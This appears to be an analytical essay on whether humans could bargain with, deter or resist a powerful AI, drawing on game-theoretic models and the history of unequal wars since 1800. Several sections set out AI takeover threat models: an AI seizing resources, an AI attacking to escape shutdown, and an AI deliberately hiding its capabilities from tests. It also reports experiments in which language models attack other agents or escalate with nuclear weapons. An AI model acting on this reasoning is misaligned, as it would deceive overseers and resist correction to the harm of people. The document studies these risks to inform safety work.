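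Suppose, again purely for illustration, that seizing everything brings the AI 100 this year and only 5 in each later year, because people stop investing, while taxing them brings 30 every year. By Thompson's formula, the AI will choose taxation if it values next year's income at 74 percent or more of this year's. Thompson expects an AI with no natural lifespan to be patient enough. He warns that designing AI systems to care only about the short term, which some researchers favour for safety, could backfire by encouraging them to seize what they can.

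The weak point is the figure of 5, which depends on the assumption that nobody can replace the people's work. Jones's comparison with Mexico depends on it too. If the AI could work the mines itself and earn 40 a year, seizure would beat taxation in every year, and a more patient AI would have even more reason to seize them. Thompson's answer is comparative advantage. Yudkowsky objects that this principle assumes that the weaker party survives and keeps its resources. Europeans who reached the Americas sometimes valued the land at least as much as the inhabitants' labour.

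In Thompson's last and bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can then produce just enough to live on and refuse to make more until the AI pays in advance, since it cannot steal goods that do not exist. This threat fails once the AI can do the work itself. Thompson and Mohseni disagree less than their conclusions suggest. People taxed forever by a superintelligence would have avoided the catastrophe that concerns Thompson, but might still be worse off than before AI.

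### Who holds the leverage

Even when AI depends on people, most of them may have no leverage. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy an essential input from any of several identical groups, the groups undercut one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal. This holds however badly the AI needs the input. A supplier keeps its leverage only if nobody can undercut it, as when one company or coalition has sole control of a chokepoint like advanced chips.

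Mohseni computed an example in which 5 percent of the population controls the computing that an AI depends on. Even if the AI doesn't care about this elite, they stay better off than before AI until the AI could produce 92 percent of its output alone. Everyone else already needs a strongly aligned AI when it could produce half its output alone. The difference arises because Mohseni assumes that everyone else has less bargaining power than the elite and loses more if bargaining fails. Without those assumptions, they would need no alignment at the halfway point either.

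Unlike competing suppliers, groups that can each do serious damage may all keep their leverage over an AI. An AI that buys chips from one supplier can ignore the others, but a deal with one nuclear-armed state does not remove the threat from the rest. However, nothing obliges these groups to use their leverage for anyone else.

Mohseni advises people to track how much of the labour, chips and power that AI needs still comes from humans. He also advises them to preserve their ability to inflict losses on AI, because that is the only leverage they would keep once it no longer depends on them, and to secure binding commitments while they can still halt the development of more independent AI. His results on when people would halt that development, and on why a capable AI might hide its abilities, concern how bargaining can fail even when both sides would gain from a deal.

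Keeping the ability to hurt an AI is also risky. By Bengio and colleagues' reasoning, a self-preserving AI would try to remove any power people had to disable it. Visible preparations to strike an AI could therefore give it a reason to attack sooner.

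## The view that costly wars break out anyway

Two sides can go to war even when both stand to lose from it. Goldstein accepts that most conflicts never become wars, but he thinks this depends on conditions people take for granted, such as a long record of past wars and slow changes in relative power. He thinks a conflict between people and AI would lack these conditions. People and AI may disagree about who would win. An AI that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's deal. If fighting starts, the two sides may not know how to limit it.

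Goldstein thinks that AI systems could wage a guerrilla war inside existing states even if they were poorly coordinated and had no government of their own.

### Strength that nobody can measure

Governments judge a rival army by its size, weapons and past wars. Developers judge AI mostly by tests, and nobody knows how to turn a score on a multiple-choice exam into a chance of winning a war. The two sides might fight mainly over data and computer networks, which has little precedent, and biological weapons would do nothing to a machine. Developers also cannot read a system's plans from its inner workings, and it may act differently in a war than in tests.

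Goldstein points out that two sides can be equally unsure who would win and still settle, so he also gives reasons why their estimates would differ. An AI may weigh evidence differently from people. People who are used to obedient machines may refuse to believe that an AI could win. Either side may also bluff, and a bluff works better when nobody can check it.

### Whether a far more capable AI would misjudge people

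Goldstein's reasons apply best to an AI about as capable as people. A far more capable one might predict people very well. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a language model trained and tested on data from 1.4 million human decisions. When Chiron simulated social science experiments, its error in estimating effect sizes was 82 to 94 percent lower than that of the methods it was compared with. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI systems now probably forecast world events about as well as superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. That comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024.

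Wars may be harder to forecast than most of these questions. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many forecasters think that AI does well where data are plentiful but struggles with geopolitics, where data are sparse. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it benefits from that conclusion. But Metaculus, which runs forecasting tournaments, also found that professional forecasters still beat AI entrants in its spring contest.

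Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, found that larger language models were better at predicting most survey answers and most choices in experiments. They were no better at reproducing some human biases, including risk aversion, and their predictions improved more slowly for groups who seldom appear in English-language web text. Both gaps could make armed resistance harder to predict, because it depends on how people treat risk, and many of the peoples who have fought occupiers belong to such groups. The largest model in the study had 70 billion parameters, so larger ones may have closed the gaps since.

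An AI can also predict an opponent well until the opponent's situation changes. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three AI models play the leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that it lost all four, but it won 75 percent of games with a deadline. In one of those games, Claude Sonnet 4 was close to victory and took an empty nuclear threat from GPT-5.2 as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. The models played only against each other, but a population facing conquest might change its behaviour just as abruptly.

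Even if the AI predicted perfectly, people might still overrate their own chances, which would bring back the deadlock that Wei Dai described. The AI could correct them by demonstrating its strength, but people who learned how strong it was might decide to shut it down.

### A rival that keeps getting stronger

People also have to worry about strength that an AI does not have yet. AI systems improve as developers give them more data and computing power, and they may eventually improve themselves. An AI that accepts a deal now may be able to get much more later, and people have little reason to believe a promise that it won't try. This is a commitment problem, and it can cause war even when each side knows exactly how strong the other is. As examples, Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor and the view that Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia's rise.

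Suppose that people and an AI divide 100 units this year and another 100 next year. A war this year would settle both divisions and destroy a fifth of all the units. People have a 90 percent chance of winning a war this year but only a 10 percent chance next year.

- If people fight now, they can expect 144 units (90 percent of 160).
- If they wait, they can get at most 128. The AI could let them have all 100 units this year, but next year it could expect 72 by fighting, so it would leave them no more than 28.

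Both sides would do better with a deal that gave people 160 units in total and the AI 40 than with a war this year, from which the AI can expect only 16. But people would have to receive at least 60 of their units next year, when the AI would no longer have any reason to hand them over.

In this example, the prospect of enough destruction can prevent a war even when power is shifting fast. People would do better to wait than to fight if war destroyed more than about 26 percent of everything, provided the AI then left them as much as it could tolerate. If it left them as little as possible, the threshold would be about 41 percent.

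Fearon has argued that bargaining can keep up with gradual shifts in power, so Goldstein worries most about sudden ones. He points to research in which language models abruptly gained new abilities as they grew. Such jumps may be easier to foresee than they look. Ziems and colleagues found that their models' prediction error fell smoothly as computing power rose, while accuracy on at least one task followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly and then quickly. Someone who tracked only accuracy would have seen a jump that they could have predicted from the error. It is less clear that this would work for military ability, which is harder to test.

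Some deals would shift the balance of power. An AI that accepted an off-switch would become weaker as soon as it agreed, and people who let an AI improve itself would make it stronger. Goldstein compares this to a dispute over the Golan Heights, where whoever holds the high ground has an advantage in the next one. He proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities, including limits on the use of AI to improve AI.

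### Halting an AI, and hiding from the halt

Mohseni models the same problem as a decision about whether to let AI development continue. People and an AI first reach an agreement. People can then halt development, which keeps the current terms for both sides, or let the AI become more capable and bargain with it again. They will halt if they expect the later agreement to leave them with less than they have now. If a given rise in the AI's independence or bargaining power would make them halt, any larger rise would too.

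Halting is rational for people here, but it can leave both sides worse off than dividing the later gains fairly. A binding promise to divide them fairly would avoid this loss. A sufficiently aligned AI would not need such a promise, but any other AI might by then be able to outwit whoever enforced it.

People can halt an AI at the right moment only if they know how capable it is, and Mohseni's other result suggests that they may not. Suppose people would halt any AI they knew was highly capable. Such an AI does better to appear weak if it loses less by hiding its abilities than the value of continuing multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. If continuing is worth 100 and tests catch 30 percent of attempts to hide, the AI will hide whenever it loses less than 70 by doing so. If tests catch 90 percent, that threshold falls to 10. The result also holds only if highly capable AIs are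 fairly rare, presumably because people would otherwise halt every AI without waiting for test results.

An AI that cares about people has the same reason to hide its capabilities if it values continuing to exist. Concealment therefore does not prove bad intentions, and people cannot use capability tests to decide when to stop if every capable AI tries to fail them. Researchers have got language models to underperform deliberately on such tests, though nobody has shown that the models do it for this reason. Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone. Goldstein's remedy for misjudgement is to measure AI better, but Mohseni's result complicates this because an AI that expects a halt has good reason to spoil the measurement.

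### When each side fears the other

A state close to a decisive lead in AI faces a similar difficulty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models such a state trying to convince a rival that it will not use the lead to violate the rival's sovereignty, because the rival may otherwise attack before the state gains it. This differs from most deterrence, which requires a state to show that it is willing to fight.

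*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) works out when the risk of shutdown would lead an AI to attack. The AI earns one unit of reward in each period until people shut it down, which they may do at any time. It can instead give up some reward once to seize control, which ends the risk of shutdown. If it values each period 1 percent less than the one before and the risk of shutdown is 1 percent per period, obedience is worth about 50 units to it and control is worth 99. It will attack if seizing control requires giving up less than the difference, 48.75 units.

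So a high enough cost can deter the AI, though peace is not certain even then, since a side that expects an attack may still do better to strike first. Below that level, Saklakov finds no stable peace, because people who understand the AI's incentives will try to shut it down, and an AI that expects this gains nothing by cooperating. The situation in Mohseni's model is less dangerous in this respect because people can halt an AI's progress and leave it with what it already has, whereas in Saklakov's model they can only shut it down.

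Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, and dropping that assumption changes the result considerably. If a failed attempt ends in shutdown, the AI in the example should attack only if its chance of success is above 51 percent, even if the attempt has no other downside. If people also cut the risk of shutdown for an obedient AI from 1 percent per period to 0.1 percent, the AI would need a 92 percent chance of success. A threat of shutdown that applies however an AI behaves does not meet Schelling's condition for deterrence, and here it gives the AI a reason to attack.

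### Wars without agreed limits

Wars often stop short of the worst that both sides could do. Goldstein, following Schelling, attributes this to conspicuous lines that each side expects the other to respect, such as a coastline or the distinction between conventional and nuclear weapons. In his example, each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

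Many of the usual limits on war would be missing between people and AI. There may be no AI civilians for people to spare in exchange for the safety of human civilians. Data centres may be inside cities, where people could not bomb them without killing other people. Goldstein suggests creating some symmetry, for instance by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. He also suggests an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, a published list that pairs each human city with a cluster of computers, so that an attack on one would be answered by an attack on the other.

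An AI trained on human writing would at least recognise the lines that people draw, but it may still cross them. In Payne's simulations, each of the three models used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games, from 64 percent for GPT-5.2 to 86 percent for Claude. But only Gemini 3 Flash deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once.

The lack of agreed limits would make a war worse, but it doesn't explain why one would start. It may make war less likely, because when both sides expect more destruction, they would prefer a wider range of deals to fighting. But that requires them to foresee the escalation, and Goldstein's other arguments are reasons to doubt that they would.

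### The attacks that never happened

Lists of wars leave out the attacks that the prospect of resistance prevented, so they can make deterrence look useless even when it works well. In a hypothetical set of 200 weak states, each has something that a strong neighbour wants. The neighbours attack 10 of the 100 states that are visibly ready for a long resistance, and 60 of the 100 that are not. Readiness has prevented 50 wars, but a list of wars would include only the 70 that happened, and deterrence failed in all of them.

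The 10 attacks on well-prepared states would also be unusual. Those attackers probably wanted the prize very badly or underestimated the resistance, since most neighbours who judged it correctly did not attack. Lists of wars will therefore contain many misjudgements even if most leaders judge well.

One way to avoid this problem is to study crises in which an attack seemed likely, whether or not it came. In 1984 the political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett counted 31 successes among 54 cases in which one state tried to protect another from attack. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same cases in 1990 and rejected most of them, often because they saw no good evidence that the supposed attacker had meant to attack. The cases also concern protection by a third state rather than a population's own resistance.

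Writers often cite Switzerland in the Second World War as an example of successful resistance without a war. After France fell in 1940, Germany and Italy controlled nearly all the land around it. German officers drew up invasion plans, but Hitler never ordered an attack. The Swiss commander, Henri Guisan, moved most of his army into the Alps. The Swiss also prepared to blow up the railway tunnels through which German coal reached Italy. Germany could probably have taken the lowland cities, but not the tunnels intact.

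But Germany had other reasons to leave Switzerland alone. Swiss factories sold it arms, and the Swiss National Bank bought its gold, much of it looted, with currency that Germany could spend abroad. From 1941 most of the German army was fighting the Soviet Union. One of the officers who planned the invasion of Switzerland thought the country might give in to an ultimatum, which suggests that he did not fear its resistance. Germany also invaded Yugoslavia in April 1941, although Yugoslavia too had mountains and a large army. The prospect of resistance may have helped to save Switzerland, but we cannot separate its effect from those of trade and Germany's other priorities.

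### Invaders who expected less resistance

Goldstein mentions the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as a possible case of an attacker that overestimated its chance of victory. The larger error was underestimating how many troops and lives the war would take. American leaders expected to defeat the Iraqi army, and their forces took Baghdad in three weeks. But before the invasion, the US Army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, told the Senate that the occupation might need several hundred thousand soldiers, and the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, dismissed the figure as far too high. About 140 American troops had died by May 2003, when President Bush announced the end of major combat. Nearly 4,500 had died by the time the United States withdrew in 2011.

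Russia misjudged both its likely losses and its chances of winning when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Its leaders expected to take Kyiv within days, but their forces retreated from the area around the city about six weeks into the invasion. Ukrainians had been open about their willingness to fight. In a December 2021 poll by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, about a third said they would take up arms against an invasion. Many Western officials also expected Russia to win quickly.

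Neither invader expected heavy resistance, so neither war is evidence that the prospect of it fails to deter. Before both invasions, leaders disregarded useful warnings. An AI that forecast better than these governments might have decided against both wars, or it might have gone ahead with a better plan.

### Announcing resistance in advance

Some states try to prevent such misjudgements by showing clearly that they are ready to resist. The Resistance Operating Concept, a 2019 guide that American special forces in Europe developed with allied countries, explains how a government can organise resistance before an invasion and lead it afterwards, from exile if necessary. These states hope that an enemy who expects a long and expensive occupation will not invade.

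Several Baltic and Nordic states have adopted similar ideas. Lithuania's constitution gives citizens the right to resist anyone who attacks the country's independence by force, and Estonia has a volunteer Defence League. Sweden and Finland practise total defence, which gives civilians and companies wartime duties alongside the army. In 2018 Sweden warned every household in a booklet that any announcement of an end to resistance would be false.

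Publicity helps deterrence but can hurt the resistance, since an occupier will hunt for its members. A government can announce that a network exists and keep the names secret, but an enemy may then doubt that the network could do much damage. People who wanted to deter an AI would face a similar problem, because if they proved they could damage it, it would also learn what to protect.

No study seems to test directly whether such plans deter. A comparison of states with and without them would be hard to interpret, because Lithuania, Estonia, Sweden and Finland all belong to NATO, which may do more to restrain Russia than any plan for resistance. Ukraine was outside the alliance. Its law on national resistance took effect on 1 January 2022, and Russia invaded less than eight weeks later. The plan did not deter Russia, but Ukraine had barely begun to carry it out.

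### Whether threats would work on an uncontrolled AI

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, doubt that deterrence would work on an uncontrolled AI. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, they argue that deterrence needs an opponent that notices threats, weighs consequences and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment. They think a highly capable AI outside human control is unlikely to do this. Once it could copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy, sanctions and even military force might have little effect. They also warn that AI could make some attacks hard to trace, and an attacker who does not expect to be caught would not fear retaliation.

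Their argument mixes a claim about how the AI makes decisions with a claim about what people can reach. They describe the AI as self-preserving, and such a system has something to lose. Saklakov argues that almost any goal-directed system does, because it cannot pursue its goal once it stops running. He relies on a theorem by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues about goals drawn at random in simple environments. Developers do not choose goals at random, so an actual AI could be an exception. Even an AI that did not mind shutdown would lose something if people destroyed what it was trying to produce.

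Experiments have found large differences between AI systems. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports that when energy was running out in a simulated world, GPT-4o attacked another agent for its energy in 83 percent of trials, while five other models never did. GPT-4o's rate fell to 17 percent when the prompt presented the situation as a game. These models are now old, and the percentages suggest only six trials for each condition.

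Some AI systems do respond to penalties. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models choose a supplier for a company under a rule that favoured certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much. Some models mostly followed the rule whatever the fine. Gemini 3 Flash followed a firmly worded version every time when the prompt mentioned no fine, 34 percent of the time when the fine was small and unlikely, and every time when it was large and likely. Grok 4.1 Fast followed a softer version 8 percent of the time under a small fine, and 92 percent of the time after news of a fine on another company. The company would have paid the fines, not the AI, so the experiment shows only that a model can take threatened fines into account.

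A weak threat may therefore be worse than none, and a strong one can also backfire. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, ranging from minor to complete surrender, but never chose any of them in 21 games.

Generous and colleagues may be wrong that an uncontrolled AI would ignore costs, but their claim that people could not impose any is harder to answer. An AI with copies on machines that nobody can find might care a great deal about its survival and still have no reason to fear retaliation.

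## Who has won wars between unequal sides since 1800

The stronger side has won most unequal wars since 1800, though far more reliably in the nineteenth century than in the late twentieth. The best-known evidence comes from *How the Weak Win Wars*, by the political scientist Ivan Arreguin-Toft (2001). He used the Correlates of War, an academic database of wars since the early nineteenth century. To measure each side's power, he multiplied its population by the size of its armed forces at the start of the war. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere, and kept only the wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's.

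In a 2005 book with the same title, Arreguin-Toft counted 200 such wars up to 2003. The weaker side won 28.5 percent of them, and its share of wins rose with each half-century.

| Period | Wars | Stronger side won | Weaker side won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% | 51.2% |

The stronger side lost only four wars in the first period, among them the Ottoman Empire's war against Greek rebels and Britain's first invasion of Afghanistan. In the 2001 article, Arreguin-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, so the weaker side's wins include some wars that it only survived.

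The political scientists Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson found a similar decline in a separate dataset of insurgencies. Lindley and Schildkraut studied 79 large wars between states from 1815 to 1991. The side that started the war won 55 percent of them overall, but only 33 percent of the 23 wars since 1945. They think leaders increasingly misjudge their chances. If attackers in general have been doing worse, the trend in unequal wars may be partly due to causes that have little to do with how the weaker side fights.

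### Matching and opposite strategies

Arreguin-Toft thinks strategy predicts the outcome of these wars better than power does. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually by beating its army. An indirect strategy aims mainly to break the enemy's will to fight. The weaker side does this through guerrilla war, and the stronger side through what he calls barbarism, such as bombing or imprisoning civilians.

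If both sides choose the same kind of strategy, the stronger side keeps its full advantage and should win quickly. If they choose different kinds, the war should drag on until the stronger side gives up. The table shows which side he expects to win in each case.

| | Weaker side defends openly | Weaker side fights as guerrillas |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronger side attacks the enemy's forces** | Stronger side | Weaker side |
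| **Stronger side attacks civilians** | Weaker side | Stronger side |

Delay matters because a huge advantage leads people to expect a quick victory. When victory is slow, leaders must either commit more troops or look incompetent, and pressure to end the war grows either way. Arreguin-Toft's main example is Vietnam, where he argues that American forces had beaten North Vietnam militarily by 1969 but had taken far longer than the public had been led to expect. The United States withdrew in 1973.

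He attributes the trend to the methods of warfare each side copied after the Second World War. The great powers built mechanised armies to fight each other in Europe, while rebels in Algeria, Cuba and Malaya imitated the guerrilla campaign that had brought Mao Zedong to power in China. Wars between the two kinds of force therefore became more common.

The results fit the theory. The stronger side won 76 percent of wars with matching strategies, and the weaker side won 63 percent of wars with opposite ones. Wars with opposite strategies also lasted longer, an average of 4.9 years compared with 2.7 for wars with matching ones. Many guerrillas had a foreign sponsor, but foreign aid alone doesn't explain the results. Weaker sides that received no outside support were still three times more likely to win with an opposite strategy than with a matching one.

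The two sides rarely used opposite strategies, however. Arreguin-Toft's figures imply that they did so in about 22 of roughly 170 wars, and that the weaker side won about 14 of those 22. The weaker side also won about 35 of the nearly 150 wars in which the strategies matched, so about seven in ten of its victories came in wars that the theory predicts it would lose.

Strategy also explains only part of the trend. Wars in which the two sides used opposite strategies rose from 2 of 34 in the first half-century to 8 of 36 in the last. By the book's count, the weaker side won about 22 wars in the last half-century, so most of those victories must have another explanation even if it won all eight of the wars with opposite strategies.

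Weaker sides also do not choose their strategies freely. Arreguin-Toft acknowledges that guerrillas need somewhere to hide and a population willing to feed them and keep their secrets. A weaker side with mountains and strong popular support might have done better than others whatever strategy it chose.

### Whether a wide gap weakens the stronger side's resolve

Mack explains such defeats by arguing that the occupier fights only a limited war. This implies, oddly, that the wider the gap in strength, the less the stronger side has to fear from losing, and the less it should be willing to sacrifice to win.

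Mack argued that dead soldiers and lost equipment affect a war's outcome only when they cause trouble at home. The American army could count the Tet offensive of 1968 as a victory because the attackers suffered very heavy losses. But after Tet, President Johnson decided not to run again, and his government refused the army's request for another 200,000 troops, the first time it had turned down such a request. Even at the peak of the ground war, the American force in Vietnam was less than a quarter of one percent of the American population, and politics prevented the United States from sending more.

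Arreguin-Toft objects that a state's strength does not reliably show how much it cares about a war. In 1899 Britain went to war with two tiny Boer republics in southern Africa because its leaders believed the sea route to India, and with it the empire, was at stake. A great power may also become more determined after it joins a war, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan.

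He adds that opposition at home takes time to build, and that Mack's theory does not explain why some unequal wars end quickly while others last much longer. If a wide gap alone produced these defeats, stronger sides should have lost about as often in the nineteenth century as in the twentieth.

This last point has two weaknesses. First, a threshold of 5 to 1 sets only a minimum for the gap, so the typical gap may have changed from one period to the next. Second, Mack was explaining the wars after 1945. He noted that earlier colonial wars met little opposition at home and that quick victories made them more popular.

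The objection about Britain is more serious. The losses a stronger side will accept depend on what it wants, and a very strong side may want something badly. Mack's explanation also requires that people on the stronger side disagree about the war. He thought this could happen even in dictatorships, where elite factions compete for resources, and pointed to quarrels within Portugal's ruling elite over its wars in Africa. But the Soviet Union crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 without comparable trouble. An AI system with a single goal and no public to answer to might be even harder to wear down this way.

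### Local allies and colonial conquest

In *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion* (2013), the political scientist Paul MacDonald challenged the usual reading of the trend. He argued that stronger sides won so often in the nineteenth century because of conditions in the colonies, including a supply of local allies. If he is right, later armies may have lost these advantages rather than become worse at fighting weaker opponents.

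Some of the most famous colonial victories support him. In the 1850s the army that held India for Britain had at least five Indian soldiers for every European one. When Britain defeated the Mahdist state at Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, about two-thirds of its army of 26,000 were Egyptian or Sudanese. Recruiting local soldiers strengthened the conqueror and weakened its opponents. So the early record of easy conquest may be weaker evidence than it seems of what a powerful outsider can do alone.

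By the middle of the twentieth century, many colonised peoples had nationalist movements that made such recruiting harder. Mack observed that occupation itself helped unite people who had been divided. But a shortage of local allies cannot explain every later defeat, because their willingness to fight mattered as well as their number. South Vietnam had a large army that fought alongside the Americans, and the Afghan government had about 300,000 soldiers and police on paper when it fell in 2021.

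### Modern insurgencies

Christopher Paul and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, directly examined willingness to fight in *Paths to Victory* (2013), which compared all 71 insurgencies that began and ended between the Second World War and 2010. In 17 of the cases they analysed, they judged that the government or its forces lacked commitment, and the insurgents won all 17. In some of these wars a foreign power had sent capable troops to help the government, so the researchers warned that would-be supporters cannot want victory more than the local government does.

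The researchers counted 29 government victories in all 71 cases, or 41 percent. For most of their comparisons, they left out 11 cases, including Algeria and Indochina, because they judged that the end of colonialism or apartheid had decided the outcome, and one more because it had no clear winner. Governments won 28 of the remaining 59, or 47 percent.

The reason given for the exclusion is that these governments were fighting "against the tide of history," but armed resistance was part of that tide. France's defeats in Indochina and Algeria helped end its empire, so leaving them out removes some of the clearest evidence that resistance can change what a stronger side is willing to do.

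In the 59 core cases, every victorious government did three things: it cut the insurgents' supply of recruits, weapons, money or shelter; it showed real commitment; and it adapted when the insurgents changed their methods. No losing government did all three. RAND also drew up a scorecard of 15 good practices and 11 bad ones. The scorecard separates the winners from the losers perfectly, but this is less impressive because RAND built it from the same wars and because some of the good practices, such as expanding the area the government has secured, come close to describing victory itself.

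Popular support mattered less than supplies. Of 14 governments that cut off the insurgents' supplies while most people still favoured the insurgents, 12 won. The three governments that had majority support but failed to cut off supplies all lost. On this evidence, a population's will to resist was seldom enough without weapons and somewhere to hide.

RAND's results also qualify Arreguin-Toft's claim that time favours the weak. The median government victory took 11 years, while the median defeat took just under eight. Many of the governments RAND studied were fighting in their own countries. A foreign army can go home if it tires of a war, but a home government may keep fighting for decades because losing would mean its end.

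### Afghanistan and other recent wars

Arreguin-Toft left the American wars in Afghanistan and Iraq out of his half-century figures because they were too recent, but his totals imply that he counted both among the 200 wars as victories for the stronger side. That was reasonable at the time, since American forces, with help from Afghan militias, had driven the Taliban from power in about two months in 2001.

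The Taliban fought on as guerrillas. According to ACLED, an organisation that collects data on political violence, they expanded their control considerably after 2018 and began to gain ground rapidly in May 2021, as American and NATO forces withdrew under an agreement signed in Doha. They took Kabul that August. Recoding this war as a win for the weaker side raises that side's share of victories in the 200 wars only from 28.5 to 29 percent. But it is hard to say whether the conflict in Afghanistan should count as one war that the United States lost, or as a short war it won followed by a long one it lost.

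The recorded outcome of a war can depend heavily on when researchers assess it. In Syria, Bashar al-Assad's government had recovered most of the country's large cities by 2018 with Russian and Iranian help, and a researcher might have recorded a government victory then. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024.

The stronger side has won other recent wars decisively. Sri Lanka destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009 after more than three decades of conflict. In September 2023 Azerbaijan, a country of about 10 million people, attacked the Armenian enclave of Nagorno-Karabakh, which had perhaps 120,000. The enclave's forces gave up within about a day, and more than 100,000 of its people fled to Armenia. Armenian forces had beaten Azerbaijan there in the early 1990s, when the two sides were much closer in strength and Armenia fought on the enclave's side, which it did not do in 2023.

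These wars are too few and too varied to extend Arreguin-Toft's trend. They show that quick conquest is still possible, even though the stronger side has become less likely to win since 1800.

### How wide the gaps were

A state reaches the 5 to 1 threshold with only about 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its opponent. Arreguin-Toft multiplies population by soldiers, which gives a ratio of about 10 to 1, and then halves it. He sometimes describes the threshold as 10 to 1 because that is the ratio before halving. He puts the ratio in Vietnam at 53 to 1. The United States had about ten times as many people as North Vietnam and about ten times as many soldiers.

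He puts every war above the threshold into one group and does not compare wars at 5 to 1 with wars at 50 or 500 to 1, so his analysis cannot show whether a wider gap makes much difference, though he expects the stronger side's advantage in wars with matching strategies to grow with the gap. The RAND researchers thought their data too coarse to support any conclusion about the ratio of government troops to insurgents. They did find that no government won until it was strong enough to make the insurgents fight as guerrillas, so some advantage was necessary for victory but far from sufficient.

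It is also doubtful that multiplying population by number of soldiers measures capability at all. Arreguin-Toft calls the measure imperfect but prefers it partly because national income figures do not go back before the 1920s. His own list of cases suggests that leaving out technology causes more than the marginal distortions he thinks it does. In three of the list's 15 defeats for the stronger side in wars that began between 1850 and 1899, the "stronger" side is China, which had an enormous population. It lost to Britain and France in the Second Opium War, to France in the 1880s and to Japan in 1895. Few historians would call these victories for the weaker side. Without them, the weaker side's share for the period falls from 19 to 16 percent.

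Power ratios are also hard to calculate for insurgencies, because somebody must decide whose population to count. On figures for 2021, the ratio of American to Taliban power, after halving, is about 75 to 1 if all Afghans count towards the Taliban's strength, and about 300 to 1 if only a quarter do.

Researchers disagree about how well military power predicts who wins. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Kenkel and Carroll found that the capability ratio, the standard measure of relative military power, was barely better than random guessing at predicting the outcomes of militarised disputes between states. They used machine learning to build a better measure. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) compares wealth, democracy and military capability as predictors of victory in wars between states, and finds military capability the strongest and most consistent. The findings may be compatible,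 because many disputes end after a threat or a brief clash, before either side has used much of its strength, whereas a war forces both to use more.

How much strength a side uses may matter more than how much it has. Around 500,000 American troops were in Vietnam at the peak, and North Vietnam's armed forces had about 256,000 members when the Americans arrived in 1965. That is a ratio of about 2 to 1, leaving out South Vietnam's army and the southern guerrillas. Arreguin-Toft defends the larger figure by arguing that what matters is the strength a state could have used. But Vietnam is a poor test of whether people can hold out against an opponent 50 times as strong, because the United States never used most of its strength there.

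The same problem affects any comparison with advanced AI. Weaker sides that held out against a small part of a great power's forces might not have survived against all of them, and an AI fighting for something it wanted badly might hold back much less.

Win rates also cannot show whether the stronger side's losses shrink as its lead grows, which is the assumption behind Mohseni's prediction that human leverage will disappear. Testing that would require figures for losses at different gaps in strength. The *Strategies and Tactics in Armed Conflict (STAC) Dataset Codebook* describes one possible source. For each internal conflict, researchers record the number of troops on each side at the height of the fighting and the number killed, and do the same for foreign armies that intervene to support the government. They separately record whether the government won militarily, compromised, agreed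 to a partition or fell, so a stalemate would not have to be treated as a defeat. But the data cover only conflicts inside a country, so they leave out many wars of conquest.

### Societies that left no war to count

Many civil and colonial wars are missing from Arreguin-Toft's analysis, as he acknowledges, because nobody recorded how many soldiers took part or how they fought. Their absence probably makes weaker sides look more successful than they were, because a society quickly destroyed by a stronger one was less likely to leave records of its army or its resistance.

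The definition of a war adds to the problem, because Arreguin-Toft requires an average of 1,000 battle deaths a year, which very small societies could not suffer for long. Tasmania had only a few thousand Aboriginal people when British settlement began in 1803. After years of fighting between them and the colonists, the authorities moved most of the survivors to a small island in the 1830s, when only about 200 were left. In California, the historian Benjamin Madley estimates, the Native population fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to 30,000 in 1870. Disease and hunger killed many of them, and much of the violence consisted of massacres rather than battles. Neither case appears in the 2001 list.

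Nobody knows how many such cases there were. If 100 were missing, adding them would lower the weaker side's share of victories from 28.5 to 19 percent. Most would belong to the nineteenth century, so the later decline in the stronger side's share would look even steeper. Some missing cases would instead raise the weaker side's share, since a people that drove off a small expedition may also have left no record. These are probably fewer, because peoples that won usually survived to describe the war.

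The record also leaves out peoples who gave in without a war because resistance seemed hopeless. This too makes the weak look more successful than they were, since those who fought probably had better prospects.

### When the stronger side can go home

When a weaker side has beaten a foreign power, the foreign power has usually withdrawn. As Mack observed, insurgents could destroy an army in the field, but its government could always raise another, and the insurgents won when the government decided not to. About 58,000 Americans died in Vietnam and nearly 2,500 American service members in Afghanistan, but the enemy did not threaten American territory or the survival of the American state in either war.

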